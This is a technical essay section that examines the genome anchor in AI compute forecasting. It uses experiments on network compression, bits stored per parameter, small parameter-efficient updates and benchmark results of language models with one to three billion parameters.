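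### Easy tasks and repetitive ones

Cotra's central network has 400,000 times as many parameters as the genome has bytes, so the anchor would require about a hundred times more compression than any of these experiments achieved. But a compression ratio partly measures how much larger than necessary the original network was.

Barabási and colleagues report that a much simpler network, with no hidden layer and only 7,840 weights, gets 93% on the handwritten digits. The g-network that achieved 94% has 1,973 parameters. Compared with the simpler network, it saves a factor of four, not 322. (The simpler network can be compressed as well. The grid version of the wiring rules came close to its accuracy with a tenth of the parameters.)

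Networks for harder tasks also compressed less. The digit network lost four percentage points of accuracy at 322-fold compression, while the photo network lost thirteen at 92-fold. When Barabási's team applied their wiring rules to a standard image network on the same photos, the compressed version got 52.5% and the ordinary version got 50.6%, with about 61,700 parameters each. The rules generated several times as many weights as the ordinary network had, which slightly improved accuracy.

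The biological details of the wiring rules may not matter much either. For the two-layer digit network, the rules did about as well as a code that multiplies a fixed table of random numbers by a small table of learned ones. This suggests many kinds of short code can handle the digits because the task is easy.

How well an indirect encoding works depends heavily on how repetitive, or regular, the task is. Clune, Ofria and Pennock tested one on a problem whose regularity they could vary. It beat a direct encoding when the problem was very regular, but the advantage disappeared quickly as regularity fell, and the direct encoding eventually did better. *On The Performance Of Indirect Encoding Across The Continuum Of Regularity* (Clune, Stanley and colleagues, 2011) suggests using an indirect encoding for the general pattern and a separate process to refine the result. *Data from: Improving HybrID*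 (2018) describes most real-world problems as mostly regular with some exceptions, and indirect encodings handle those exceptions badly.

One experiment shows how well a short code can do when a task is very regular. In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) had networks determine whether the last few digits in a stream of ones and zeros contained an odd or even number of ones. They added copies of a module with 20 to 80 neurons as the number of digits to remember grew. Connecting two 80-neuron modules takes 6,400 weights, so an ordinary network's parameter count grows steadily with the task. They instead trained a g-network to generate these connections, passing the error straight back to its parameters. The g-network's size stayed almost constant while the task grew to 40 digits.

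However, the task requires the same operation at every step, and the g-network generated very similar connections between every pair of neighbouring modules. The brain also has some repetition, most obviously in the cerebellum. If human intelligence comes mostly from repeating one good circuit, a short code could specify much of what it requires, but these experiments give much less reason to expect this if intelligence depends on thousands of specialised circuits.

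The code might also leave out the exact connections. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) describes work by Stöckl, Lang and Maass, who evolved only the probabilities that different types of neuron would connect. The resulting networks could control movement without first learning how. Adam Gaier and David Ha went further in 2019 and searched for network layouts that perform a task even with random weights. Both results suggest that a short code can sometimes leave much of the detail to chance, as the genome apparently does.

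*Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (2026) reports that networks grown from an artificial genome had an 8.4-fold advantage in competence over randomly wired ones. This doesn't show that growing a network is the best way to specify one, because random wiring is a weak baseline and the experiment didn't include HyperNEAT or any other optimised code.

### The genome as a generative model

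In all these experiments, the researchers chose the rule that turns the code into a network, whereas evolution had to produce both the code and the rule. In *The Genomic Code*, Mitchell and Cheney (2024) explain how the two might fit together by comparing the genome to the code inside an autoencoder.

An autoencoder is a neural network with a narrow middle layer. The first half, the encoder, reduces a picture of a horse to a short list of numbers called latent variables. The second half, the decoder, turns the list back into a picture. The list is too short to record every pixel, so the network has to learn what pictures of horses have in common, and some autoencoders can generate new pictures of horses. In Mitchell and Cheney's comparison, evolution is the encoder, DNA is the list of latent variables and the growing embryo is the decoder.

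They prefer this to calling the genome a blueprint, because no stretch of DNA corresponds to a particular part of the body as a line on a blueprint corresponds to a wall. Most traits depend on many genes, and most genes affect many traits. The comparison also allows for chance, because a variational autoencoder stores ranges instead of exact values and picks from them at random, so the same code can produce slightly different horses. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* describes a later version of the genomic bottleneck in which a g-network similarly gives a range for each weight.

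The comparison partly answers Cotra's worry that a small change to a compact code would disrupt the whole model. In some programs that generate faces, people can change a face's age without changing its glasses, even though each number in the code affects many features. Animal breeders can likewise change one trait without shifting the average of the others. Mitchell and Cheney suggest that evolution tends to produce codes like this when different parts of the environment vary independently.

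But that helps an engineer only if the engineer's code has the same property. Mitchell and Cheney note that researchers who simulate artificial life usually design the decoding rule by hand and then search for good codes. A poor rule could make good codes very hard to find, even if many exist.

Mitchell and Cheney also describe several differences between organisms and autoencoders. Natural selection doesn't use gradients. An embryo builds new decoders as it grows, since each new type of cell reads different parts of the genome. Development also relies on physics that the genome doesn't have to encode, such as how proteins fold and tissues stretch. A simulated embryo would need some simulated physics to replace this.

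The size of the decoder is a more serious problem for the genome anchor. An autoencoder's list of numbers only has to pick out one horse, because the decoder's weights already contain what the network has learned about horses in general. A list of a hundred numbers might need a decoder with millions of weights, so the length of the list is a poor measure of how much the whole system had to learn.

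If an AI developer's compact code worked only with a large trained decoder, the decoder's parameters would have to count as well. Cells probably avoid this problem, because the genome also encodes nearly all of the machinery that reads it. The genomic bottleneck experiment avoids it too, because its decoding rule is just to run the g-network on each pair of labels.

### How much training a short code needs

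Cotra's formula predicts that, with α at 0.8, a code with 322 times fewer parameters needs about a hundred times fewer data points. But in the digit experiment, finding the code took 500 rounds of 10,000 images, or 5 million in total, while training an ordinary network took about 20 passes through 60,000 images, or 1.2 million. This shows that finding a short code can require processing more images than training the network it describes. It isn't a fair test of direct search, though, because every round also trained the full-sized network.

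Barabási and colleagues ran a better test using Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. A network is given one example of each of five unfamiliar characters, makes two small adjustments to its weights, and then has to recognise new examples. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. An outer loop adjusts the wiring rules so that the networks they generate learn well from these examples. This matches the genome anchor unusually closely, because in both cases a short code specifies a network that can learn.

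| Code | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 89.5% |
| Wiring rules, 10-fold compression | 90.5% |
| Wiring rules, 25-fold compression | 89.3% |
| Grid version, 500-fold compression | 86.1% |
| Grid version, 1,000-fold compression | 83.2% |

The short codes specified good learners, and gradient descent found these codes without first training an ordinary network. But all four compressed codes took longer than the ordinary network to reach their best accuracy. By Cotra's formula, the 25-fold compressed code should have needed only about a thirteenth as many data points as the ordinary network.

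The ordinary network reached its peak sooner partly because it then began to overfit, fitting the training characters too closely and getting worse at new ones. The compressed codes didn't overfit, so a short code may need fewer different examples even if it needs more training steps. That would help where data is scarce, but it wouldn't much reduce the computation required under the genome anchor, because running a model through an old simulated life again takes as much computation as running it through a new one.

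Training a g-network directly can also be unreliable. Hamidi and colleagues found that, depending on their random starting values, some g-networks began improving quickly and others only after a delay, though most recovered within a reasonable time. Ordinary networks were much less sensitive to their starting values. The experiment measured how many parameters a growing task required, not how many examples, so it can't show whether data needs grow with the length of the code, as they do in Cotra's formula.

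Short codes look better when the search method is evolution. *Searching for Minimal Neural Networks in Fourier Space* (Koutnik, Gomez and Schmidhuber, 2010) reports that encoding a network's weights as wave patterns greatly sped up the search on tasks such as balancing a pole. *L-System Genetic Encoding for Scalable Neural Network Evolution* (2026) compares a direct encoding with an L-system, a set of rewriting rules like those biologists use to describe how plants branch. After 1,000 generations, simulated creatures with the L-system code found 2.7 times as much food as those with the direct encoding, and 5.8 times as much in a maze new to them.

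Even with evolution, indirect encodings don't always have an advantage. In *The Cost of Becoming* (2026), robots evolved with a direct encoding had a median fitness of 1.61, compared with 1.48 for robots that developed from a code over time and 1.27 for robots built from a code without development. The difference between the first two could easily be chance. Development also made small changes to the code less likely to produce small changes in the robot, which is the kind of difficulty Cotra feared for gradient descent.

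The successes with evolution don't carry over easily to the anchor. Koutnik, Cuccu and colleagues (2013), in *Evolving Large-Scale Neural Networks for Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call it infeasible to evolve each weight separately in networks with tens of thousands of weights, and a short code gets around that limit. Gradient descent already trains networks with many billions of weights, so it has much less to gain from a shorter code. The anchor combines a genome-sized code with the efficiency of gradient descent, but much of that efficiency may depend on having many weights to adjust.

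If training a code took as many data points as training the network it generates, the genome anchor's median would rise about 30,000-fold, from 3e33 to 1e38 FLOP. The long-horizon network's median is also 1e38 FLOP, so the size of the genome would not affect the compute required. The Omniglot result is closer to this case than to the one Cotra's formula describes, but a network that recognises handwritten characters is weak evidence about a model with the processing power of a brain.

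## How many bits a trained parameter holds

Cotra's conversion assumes that one trained parameter can substitute for one byte, or eight bits, of DNA. She doesn't defend that rate in her report, and the storage size of the weights doesn't measure how much information they have learned. For example, a network with a billion 16-bit weights takes up 2 gigabytes whether developers train it on the whole internet or on ten sentences.

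A weight's storage size is only an upper limit on how much information it can hold. Researchers can also measure how much training data a network retains per weight, by training it on facts or random strings and checking how much it can reproduce. A genome specifies how a brain works, so the closest equivalent to genome size is the description length of what a network does, however its weights are stored. Neither storage size nor retained training data quite measures this.

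### Filling networks with facts and random strings

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained language models on biographies of up to 20 million invented people. Each person has a birth date, a birth city, a university, a subject and an employer, all drawn at random from lists of known length. Specifying a city from a list of 200 takes log2(200), or 7.6 bits, and specifying all of one person's details takes about 48 bits, plus a few for the name. A trained model's accuracy then gives the minimum number of bits it has stored.

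Across many sizes and designs, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7.5e8 parameters could store the facts about nearly 30 million of these people. It could also use those facts to answer questions, not only recite the training text.

A network's capacity seems to depend much more on how many parameters it has than on how many calculations each one takes part in. Allen-Zhu and Li tested mixture-of-experts models that used only 8.8% of their parameters for each token, and these stored just 1.3 times less than ordinary models. Under the architecture reading, by contrast, each parameter takes part in millions of operations. Nobody has measured whether so much reuse would let a parameter hold more, but a 16-bit parameter can't hold more than 16 bits.

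Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, wanted to separate memorization from generalization. A model that adds two numbers correctly may have learned to add without ever seeing that sum. So they trained small models, with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters, on strings of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token takes 11 bits, so each string takes 704. The strings contain no patterns, so a model can predict them only by remembering them. If a string can be encoded in 200 bits using the trained model, the model has memorized the other 504.

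As the team added strings, the total memorized rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Switching from 16-bit to 32-bit weights raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so almost none of the extra storage held memorized data. Morris and colleagues consider their figures lower bounds, because gradient descent may not find the best way to pack the data. Repetition also affected how much the models memorized. On the largest dataset, with 8 million strings, one model had memorized little more than half as much by the end of training as it did on smaller datasets.

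Other tests give lower numbers. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measures 0.78 bits per parameter for models memorizing random labels, and *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) reports 0.5 to 1 for 100-bit sequences. In both, capacity grew in proportion to the number of parameters, so the results differ only in the rate. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) finds at least 2 bits per parameter in a small set of weights added to an existing model.

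Ordinary training probably stores facts much less efficiently than in these experiments. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful text with seven parts junk, models stored 20 times less of the useful knowledge after 100 exposures. Putting a marker at the start of each useful passage reduced the loss to a factor of two. They estimate that a well-trained model with 7 billion parameters could hold everything in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a much less optimistic estimate, that memorizing all the facts in the Wikidata database would take about a trillion parameters with 100 passes through the data.

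### Rounding the weights

Quantization means rounding a network's weights so that each one takes fewer bits to store. Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding their models' weights to 8 bits did not reduce capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it from 2 bits per parameter to 0.7.

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless reports that developers round the parameters of ordinary language models to 4 bits or fewer each with only a minor loss in performance. This is probably because most models store less than they could. Allen-Zhu and Li had filled their models with as many facts as they could hold, whereas Qiu and colleagues say that developers typically stop training a modern model far short of its capacity. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) supports this explanation, since it found that rounding does more damage to models trained on more data.

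Developers can also train with coarse weights from the start. In Microsoft's BitNet b1.58 2B4T, a 2025 language model with about two billion parameters, each weight is −1, 0 or 1, so it can hold at most log2(3), or about 1.58, bits. Microsoft reported that the model scored close to ordinary models of similar size. A network of this kind would need at least 3.8 billion parameters to hold as many bits as the genome.

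### Measuring what a network has learned

Rounding the weights gives a poor estimate of description length, because the estimate grows with the number of weights even if the network has learned almost nothing. An older alternative is to send the training data, since anyone with the data and the training program can rebuild the network. But most of the bits in that message encode incidental choices of wording that don't affect what the network learns.

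*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) shows how to subtract most of that waste. Suppose a network compresses a text while learning from it. The early parts compress badly because the network hasn't learned much yet. The total number of bits used, minus the number the finished network would need for the same text, is roughly an upper limit on the description length of the network's parameters.

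Requential coding, the method of Qiu and colleagues, produces an actual message. The sender and the receiver start with identical copies of an untrained "student" network and the same random number generator, so both can generate the same candidate texts. The sender uses a stronger "teacher" network, which the receiver doesn't have, to choose one. The sender transmits the number of the chosen text, and both copies of the student train on it. When the student's predictions are already close to the teacher's, almost any candidate is acceptable, so the number takes very few bits. After many rounds, the receiver has the trained student without having seen the teacher or the original data.

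For language models trained with the best balance of size and data, the full description takes about 1 bit per parameter. These models see about 20 tokens per parameter, so each token adds about a twentieth of a bit to the description. A better code might shorten it further. Qiu and colleagues also found that, among models with equal performance, the larger ones had shorter descriptions, so the number of parameters can be a misleading measure of how much a network has learned.

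Researchers also use description length to prove generalization bounds, which guarantee that a model won't do much worse on new data than on its training data. There are at most 2^C different models with descriptions of C bits, so if C is small compared with the amount of training data, it is unlikely that any of them fits the data well by accident.

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, give the example of a model with one parameter per 20 training tokens, weights rounded to 3 bits and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The main term in their bound is the description length per training token, multiplied by the loss from guessing at random:

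(1/20 × 3 × ln 2) × ln(50,000) ≈ 0.10 × 10.8 ≈ 1.1 nats per token

Smaller terms bring the guaranteed gap to about 1.8 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The training loss is around 2 nats and random guessing would give 10.8, so the guarantee is loose but still keeps the loss well below that of random guessing. Halving the description would halve the main term.

This supports the anchor's basic idea that a search over shorter descriptions needs fewer examples, but it doesn't support Cotra's numbers. A simpler bound applies when the examples are independent, as separate simulated lives would be. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, start from this version, in which the number of examples is approximately:

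bits × ln 2 / (2 × gap²)

For the genome's 6e9 bits and a gap of 0.1 on a score between 0 and 1, the bound is about 2e11 lives, over a hundred times the number the anchor's median implies. Fewer might well be enough in practice, because the bound has to cover the worst case.

### Large improvements from tiny updates

Some changes in a network's abilities take surprisingly little information. In 2018 Chunyuan Li and colleagues proposed measuring the "intrinsic dimension" of a task. They started from a network with random weights, chose a limited number of random directions in which the weights could move, and trained only the distance in each direction. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest number of directions that gives good performance, and it can be far smaller than the number of weights. In 2020 Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta applied the idea to fine-tuning, which means training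 an existing language model a little further for a particular task.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, has made small updates of this kind common. It leaves the original table of weights, W, unchanged and adds the product of two thin tables:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. The thinnest possible B and A have 4,096 numbers each.

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) explains why such updates are often enough for reinforcement learning. When a model is trained only on whether its final answer to a maths problem was right, each attempt provides about one bit. In one of the company's experiments, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems, which could provide at most 320,000 bits. The smallest update to that model had 3 million parameters and worked as well as training all 8 billion.

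DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning on 5.3 million attempts. By the same accounting, the model absorbed at most 5.3 million bits, or about 660 kilobytes. This limit applies to policy gradient methods, which make successful behaviour more likely. Thinking Machines points out that a method that also learned to predict its surroundings could get much more information from each attempt.

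*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) describes TinyLoRA, a method that fixes a set of random changes to a network in advance and trains only a few numbers that control how strongly to apply each one. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train 13 of these numbers, or 26 bytes, in a language model with about 7.6 billion parameters. The model then scored 91% on a set of school maths problems. The paper gives two scores for the model before training, 76% and 88.2%, so the improvement was either about 15 points or less than 4.

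The harder tests are more informative. Across six sets of maths problems, training 13 parameters raised the average score from 40.3% to 50.1%. Training all the parameters raised it to 55.2%, so 13 parameters gave about two thirds of that improvement. Training on worked solutions instead of rewards was much less effective with so few parameters, probably because the model had to learn the wording of each solution as well as the useful part.

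Twenty-six bytes can't contain instructions for doing mathematics. The team suggests that the model already had the knowledge and mostly needed to change its style, for example by writing longer answers. This fits their finding that tiny updates helped only the larger models. Qwen models also needed only about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models, perhaps because Qwen had already been trained on similar problems.

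Even memorizing random data depends on the parameters that stay fixed. *Memorization for Good* (2023) found that a pretrained GPT-2 could memorize random orderings of bytes by adjusting only 1,000 numbers, but a version that started from random weights couldn't do this efficiently. So the size of an update measures only the change to a particular model, whose own size has to be counted separately.

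Generalization bounds show how much the starting point matters. Lotfi and colleagues trained models from random weights through a compressed update, so the update describes everything the model learned. The version of their 124-million-parameter model with the best bound had a loss of 10.53 bits per token on new text, compared with 4.35 for the ordinary version and 15.62 for random guessing. The compressed model often wrote ungrammatical text.

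Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, instead started from a pretrained model with 4 billion parameters. They trained a "teacher" with a large update, trained a "student" to imitate it with a tiny update, and then rounded the student's numbers to five levels. The student kept 84 to 97% of the teacher's performance. Bridgewater AIA Labs' *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) explains that with about 500,000 training problems, the bound is useful only if the update fits in a few kilobytes. The bound doesn't count the pretrained model, because its parameters were set before this training began.

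A genome has to specify a brain without a pretrained brain to modify, so the success of tiny updates to pretrained models is not evidence that a genome-sized model could be generally capable. It is more relevant to the long-horizon data reading, which adds slow training to an ordinary large network. If training on tasks that take years took no more episodes than DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million, it would need about 9e30 FLOP, not much more than the 6.5e30 for the network's quick training. But models can first learn mathematical reasoning from the great deal of it that people have written down, and pretraining may not prepare them as well for skills that take years to show results.

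### Converting the genome into parameters

Cotra's conversion rate requires every parameter to hold eight bits, more than twice the 3.6 bits that Morris and colleagues typically measured. The table replaces the eight bits with their figure and with Allen-Zhu and Li's figure of 2 bits. As before, compute is proportional to P^0.8.

| What is counted | Bits | Parameters at 3.6 bits each | Parameters at 2 bits each | Median training FLOP |
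|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole genome | 6e9 | 1.7e9 | 3e9 | 6e33–9e33 |
| A functional tenth of it | 6e8 | 1.7e8 | 3e8 | 9e32–1.4e33 |
| Functional DNA, allowing for harmless variation | 1.3e8–2.6e8 | 3.6e7–7.2e7 | 6.5e7–1.3e8 | 3e32–7e32 |

For the whole genome, the measured rates raise the anchor's median of 3e33 FLOP two- or threefold. At the 1 bit per parameter that Qiu and colleagues found, the median would be 1.6e34, the same as when the genome is counted in bits. At half a bit, the lowest measurement, it would be about 2.8e34, nine times the original. All of these rates keep the parameter count well within Cotra's range.

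Her two simplifications also partly cancel, because counting the whole genome makes the estimate too high and assuming eight bits per parameter makes it too low. If only a tenth of the genome is counted and each parameter holds one bit, the median is 2.5e33, very close to her original estimate.

A parameter's capacity for facts may not be the right thing to measure. A language model has to store facts in its weights that a genome doesn't hold, such as facts about Paris. A model with 1.7e9 parameters might therefore have much less room for general methods than a genome with the same number of bits.

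Some of what a genome holds does resemble a list of facts, though. The amino acid sequence of a neuron's receptor is hard to guess, like a stranger's birthday, so a memory test seems reasonable for such information. It is much less suitable for wiring rules. The rule for detecting an edge in an image is short, but a network that doesn't share weights between positions has to learn a separate copy of it for every part of the image, so it would hold far less than 1 bit of new information per parameter.

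The conversions are therefore better read as minimum parameter counts. A network with 3.6 bits of capacity per parameter needs at least 1.7e9 parameters to store 6e9 arbitrary bits, but it might need many more to carry out the rules those bits describe. The difference can be large, since compact codes can generate much larger networks.

Limited capacity may make a network more likely to learn rules. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorized individual passages until their capacity was nearly full. Once the text exceeded that capacity, the models began to do better on new text, perhaps because they had to store patterns that many passages shared. Byrnes made a similar argument about the small size of the genome.

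No measurement yet isolates the part of a network's description that corresponds to a learning algorithm. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes a measure of how much structure, as opposed to random detail, a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. But the measure counts all such structure, whether or not it is useful for a particular task, so grammar and geography would both contribute.

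Estimating compute from the bits that training supplies avoids having to convert bits into parameters. If each simulated life ends in a single reward worth about one bit, as an attempt at a maths problem does, one life per byte of the genome would supply at most 7.5e8 bits, an eighth of what the genome can hold. Supplying all 6e9 bits would take at least 6e9 lives, or about 1e34 FLOP, however many parameters the model had. Supplying only the 16 to 33 megabytes of functional information would take at least 2.2e32 to 4.5e32 FLOP. Rewards during each life, or training the model to predict what it will see next, could supply many more bits per life and so reduce the number of lives needed.

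## What language models with about a billion parameters can do

In 2019, GPT-2 was one of the largest language models, with 1.5 billion parameters. Models of about that size now run on phones. Their abilities are a lower bound on what a genome's worth of parameters can do.

### From GPT-2 to the small models of 2026

MATH is a collection of competition problems that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2021. GPT-2 solved 6.9% of them, even after extra training on mathematics. On 500 problems from the same collection, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-2B solves 85.8% and MiniCPM5-2B solves 94.6%, according to OpenBMB's *MiniCPM5-2B*. (OpenBMB is the Chinese group that built the second model. It has 2.5 billion parameters, about half a billion of which only convert tokens into numbers the network can use.)

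Small models have also improved on general knowledge, though by less. Hendrycks's team found that GPT-2 got 32% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, where guessing gets 25%. On a corrected subset of these questions, MiniCPM5-2B gets 84.7%. Alibaba's Qwen team reports 59.5% for Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has almost exactly as many parameters as the genome has bytes.

Small models come closest to large ones in mathematics. The AIME is an exam for strong American high-school students, and its answers are whole numbers up to 999, so guessing doesn't help. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (Xu, Zhou et al., 2025) describes VibeThinker-1.5B, which scored 74.4% on the 2025 exam. Its base model scored 4.3%, and the extra training cost $7,800. The original DeepSeek R1, with over 400 times as many parameters, scored 70%.

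The same group at the Chinese company Sina Weibo later built a model with 3 billion parameters. *VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that it scored 94.3% on the 2026 AIME. On 400 problems at International Mathematical Olympiad level, it scored 76.4%, close to the 78.3% of DeepSeek V3.2, which has 671 billion parameters. The team removed training examples that overlapped with the tests. The model also solved 96.1% of the problems in programming contests held between late April and the end of May 2026, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain its scores.

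The table gives OpenBMB's figures for three models of about two billion parameters and one of about four billion.

| Test (scores in %) | Qwen3.5-2B | Gemma-4-E2B | MiniCPM5-2B | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 29.0 | 39.8 | 86.5 | 82.7 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (contest programming) | 20.2 | 42.9 | 69.1 | 56.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs in real software) | 5.0 | 2.0 | 46.4 | 33.6 |
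| SWE-bench Pro (harder software tasks) | 0.8 | 0.0 | 14.4 | 28.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (working from a command line) | 3.0 | 0.4 | 8.6 | 25.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 45.6 | 43.3 | 70.2 | 77.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 2.6 | 4.8 | 8.9 | 9.9 |

Most of these scores, including those for its rivals, come from OpenBMB's own tests. OpenBMB doesn't seem to have treated its rivals unfairly. For example, it measured Qwen3.5-2B at 80.0% on the corrected MMLU questions, and Qwen reports 79.6%. The last three rows come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently.

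MiniCPM5-2B beats the larger Qwen model on the first three tests and loses on the other four. It wins one SWE-bench test and loses the other, which is odd because both involve repairing software. OpenBMB may have trained it most heavily on tasks like those in the better-known test, in which case its 46.4% score there overstates its general programming ability.

Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Tiny Open Source AI Models (≤4B)* covers even newer models and combines many tests into one score. Liquid AI's LFM3-1.7B scores 216, MiniCPM5-2B scores 221 and Qwen3.5-2B scores 177. The best model under two billion parameters therefore scores nearly as high as the best at two and a half billion.

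Researchers at Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest proposed a "densing law" for this trend in 2024. They defined a model's density as the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its performance, divided by the number it has. They found that the highest density among open models doubled in a little over three months.

An independent test gives a similar rate. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that MiniCPM5-2B matched Qwen3.5-9B on its overall index. Qwen3.5-9B dates from March and has nearly four times as many parameters, so ability per parameter doubled almost twice in six months. But on a test of factual knowledge, MiniCPM5-2B answered 8% of questions correctly, half as many as the larger model, so knowledge per parameter rose much less.

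Because of the densing law, the genome anchor shouldn't treat a parameter count as a fixed level of ability. A model with 1.5 billion parameters built with 2019 methods scored 7% on MATH, and nobody could have inferred from that score how well a model of the same size would do seven years later. Ability per parameter can't keep rising forever, because a parameter holds only a few bits, but nobody knows how close today's small models are to the limit.

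### What small models still lack

The largest models are well ahead of models this small on most tasks. Epoch AI's *Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B)* lists the best score by any model as 97% on GPQA Diamond and 100% on a set of mock AIME exams. MiniCPM5-2B is about 27 points behind on GPQA Diamond. Qwen3.5-0.8B gets 11.9% on GPQA, less than half the score expected from random guessing, perhaps because it often fails to reach an answer.

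The clearest gap in these models is factual knowledge. MiniCPM5-2B answered only 29% of the factual questions from Artificial Analysis, and got about a quarter of those right. Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026) found that the smaller MiniCPM5-1B also declined to answer most of the questions, while other models of its size guessed and were usually wrong.

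To explain this pattern, Xu and colleagues hypothesize that a small network can hold the skills needed for checkable reasoning, as in mathematics and programming, because the same few operations work on many problems. These operations are searching, testing constraints and correcting errors. General knowledge, on their account, needs a larger network because each additional fact takes up more of the network's capacity. Their own models fit this hypothesis, since both are close to the best on mathematics and noticeably behind on general knowledge.

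Byrnes objected to the genome anchor on the grounds that a trained model has to hold what a person learns in a lifetime, while a genome doesn't. A model could leave most facts out of its weights and look them up, which would give the anchor some support. It would still have to know enough about a subject to search for the right thing and understand the result. With web search, MiniCPM5-2B scores 88.7% on a set of research questions from the GAIA test, and Qwen3.5-2B scores 47.9%.

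Small models also struggle with long or unfamiliar work. On a set of tasks drawn from real jobs, Artificial Analysis gives MiniCPM5-2B an Elo rating of 831, against 1,000 for human professionals. This gap implies that judges would prefer the model's work about 27% of the time, which is impressive for a model this small. But it passed 1% of a set of tasks involving professional documents and scored zero on CritPt, a test of research-level physics.

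Those two results are weaker evidence of a limit than they look, because larger models also do badly on some of these tests. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, with about eight times as many parameters, passed only 2% of the document tasks.

### Running the same parameters more often

None of these models is a direct test of the architecture reading. An ordinary network performs about two FLOP per parameter on each pass, so a genome-sized one would need an enormous number of passes to reach the processing power Cotra assumed:

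1e16 / (2 × 7.5e8) ≈ 6.7 million passes per subjective second

A language model reading at human speed makes about five forward passes per second. That comes to 7.5e9 FLOP per subjective second, less than a tenth of what Cotra assumed for a brain between a bee's and a mouse's.

The easiest way to get more computation out of the same parameters is to let the model write out its reasoning before it answers. OpenBMB's MiniCPM5-1B is a good example because it is close to the genome in size. The AI Bench's *MiniCPM5-1B (Apache 2.0, OPD-trained)* lists it at 1.08 billion parameters, or 679 million without the ones that represent tokens. When a user ran it on the 2026 AIME, it got 3 of the 30 problems right, and the user asked why OpenBMB had reported 40%. According to a reply on the discussion page for OpenBMB's *MiniCPM5-1B*, the user had cut responses off at about 16,000 tokens. The model writes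 about 33,000 tokens per problem on average, and OpenBMB had allowed 65,000.

This fourfold difference overstates the benefit of longer reasoning, because a model trained to be brief would have solved more than three problems within the lower limit. Qwen's figures are a fairer comparison because its models have a mode for answering directly. Reasoning before answering raises Qwen3.5-2B's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from 55.3% to 66.5%, and the 0.8B model's score from 29.7% to 42.3%. But it lowers the smaller model's score on a test of following instructions from 52.1% to 44.0%.

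Even 33,000 tokens is very little computation by the anchor's standards:

2 × 1.08e9 × 33,000 ≈ 7e13 FLOP

Looking back over earlier text might double or triple that. The AIME gives people three hours for 15 problems, or 12 minutes each. In 12 minutes, the anchor's model would perform 7e18 FLOP, about 100,000 times as much.

Longer reasoning also does not fully make up for a lack of parameters. *Qwen3.5 small models* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-2B generated about 390 million tokens on Artificial Analysis' tests and scored 16, while the 4B model generated 240 million and scored 27. The 4B model uses about twice as much computation per token, so the two models used roughly the same amount in total. The 2B model may also have wasted many of its tokens repeating itself.

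Looped transformers reuse their weights differently, by passing each token through the same stack of layers several times before producing the next token, whereas an ordinary transformer does so once. The design in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* also learns how many times to repeat the loop. Four loops give four times the depth with no extra parameters. According to *LT2*, a looped model with 1.4 billion parameters, Ouro-hybrid-1.4B, is competitive with ordinary models of 3 to 4 billion. Its developers replaced some of the usual attention mechanism, which compares each token with all the earlier ones, because repeating those comparisons on every loop takes a lot of computation for long texts.

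So a few loops improve a model about as much as doubling or tripling its parameters. Ouro's original developers concluded that looping helped their models use knowledge better but didn't let them store more of it, which fits the split between reasoning and knowledge in the VibeThinker models. In 2025, Jonas Geiping and colleagues built a "recurrent-depth" model with 3.5 billion parameters. It kept improving on some reasoning tests until it was using as much computation as an ordinary model with 50 billion parameters, about 14 times its size. Commercial developers have started using looping too. In November 2026, Thinking Machines released Inkling 2 Mini, a looped transformer that anyone can download.

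The most extreme example is the Tiny Recursive Model, which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau published in 2025. It has 7 million parameters in two layers and solves each puzzle by running the network a few hundred times to improve a draft answer. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, and 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, beating many large language models of the time. It also solved 87% of a set of very hard sudokus after training on about a thousand examples.

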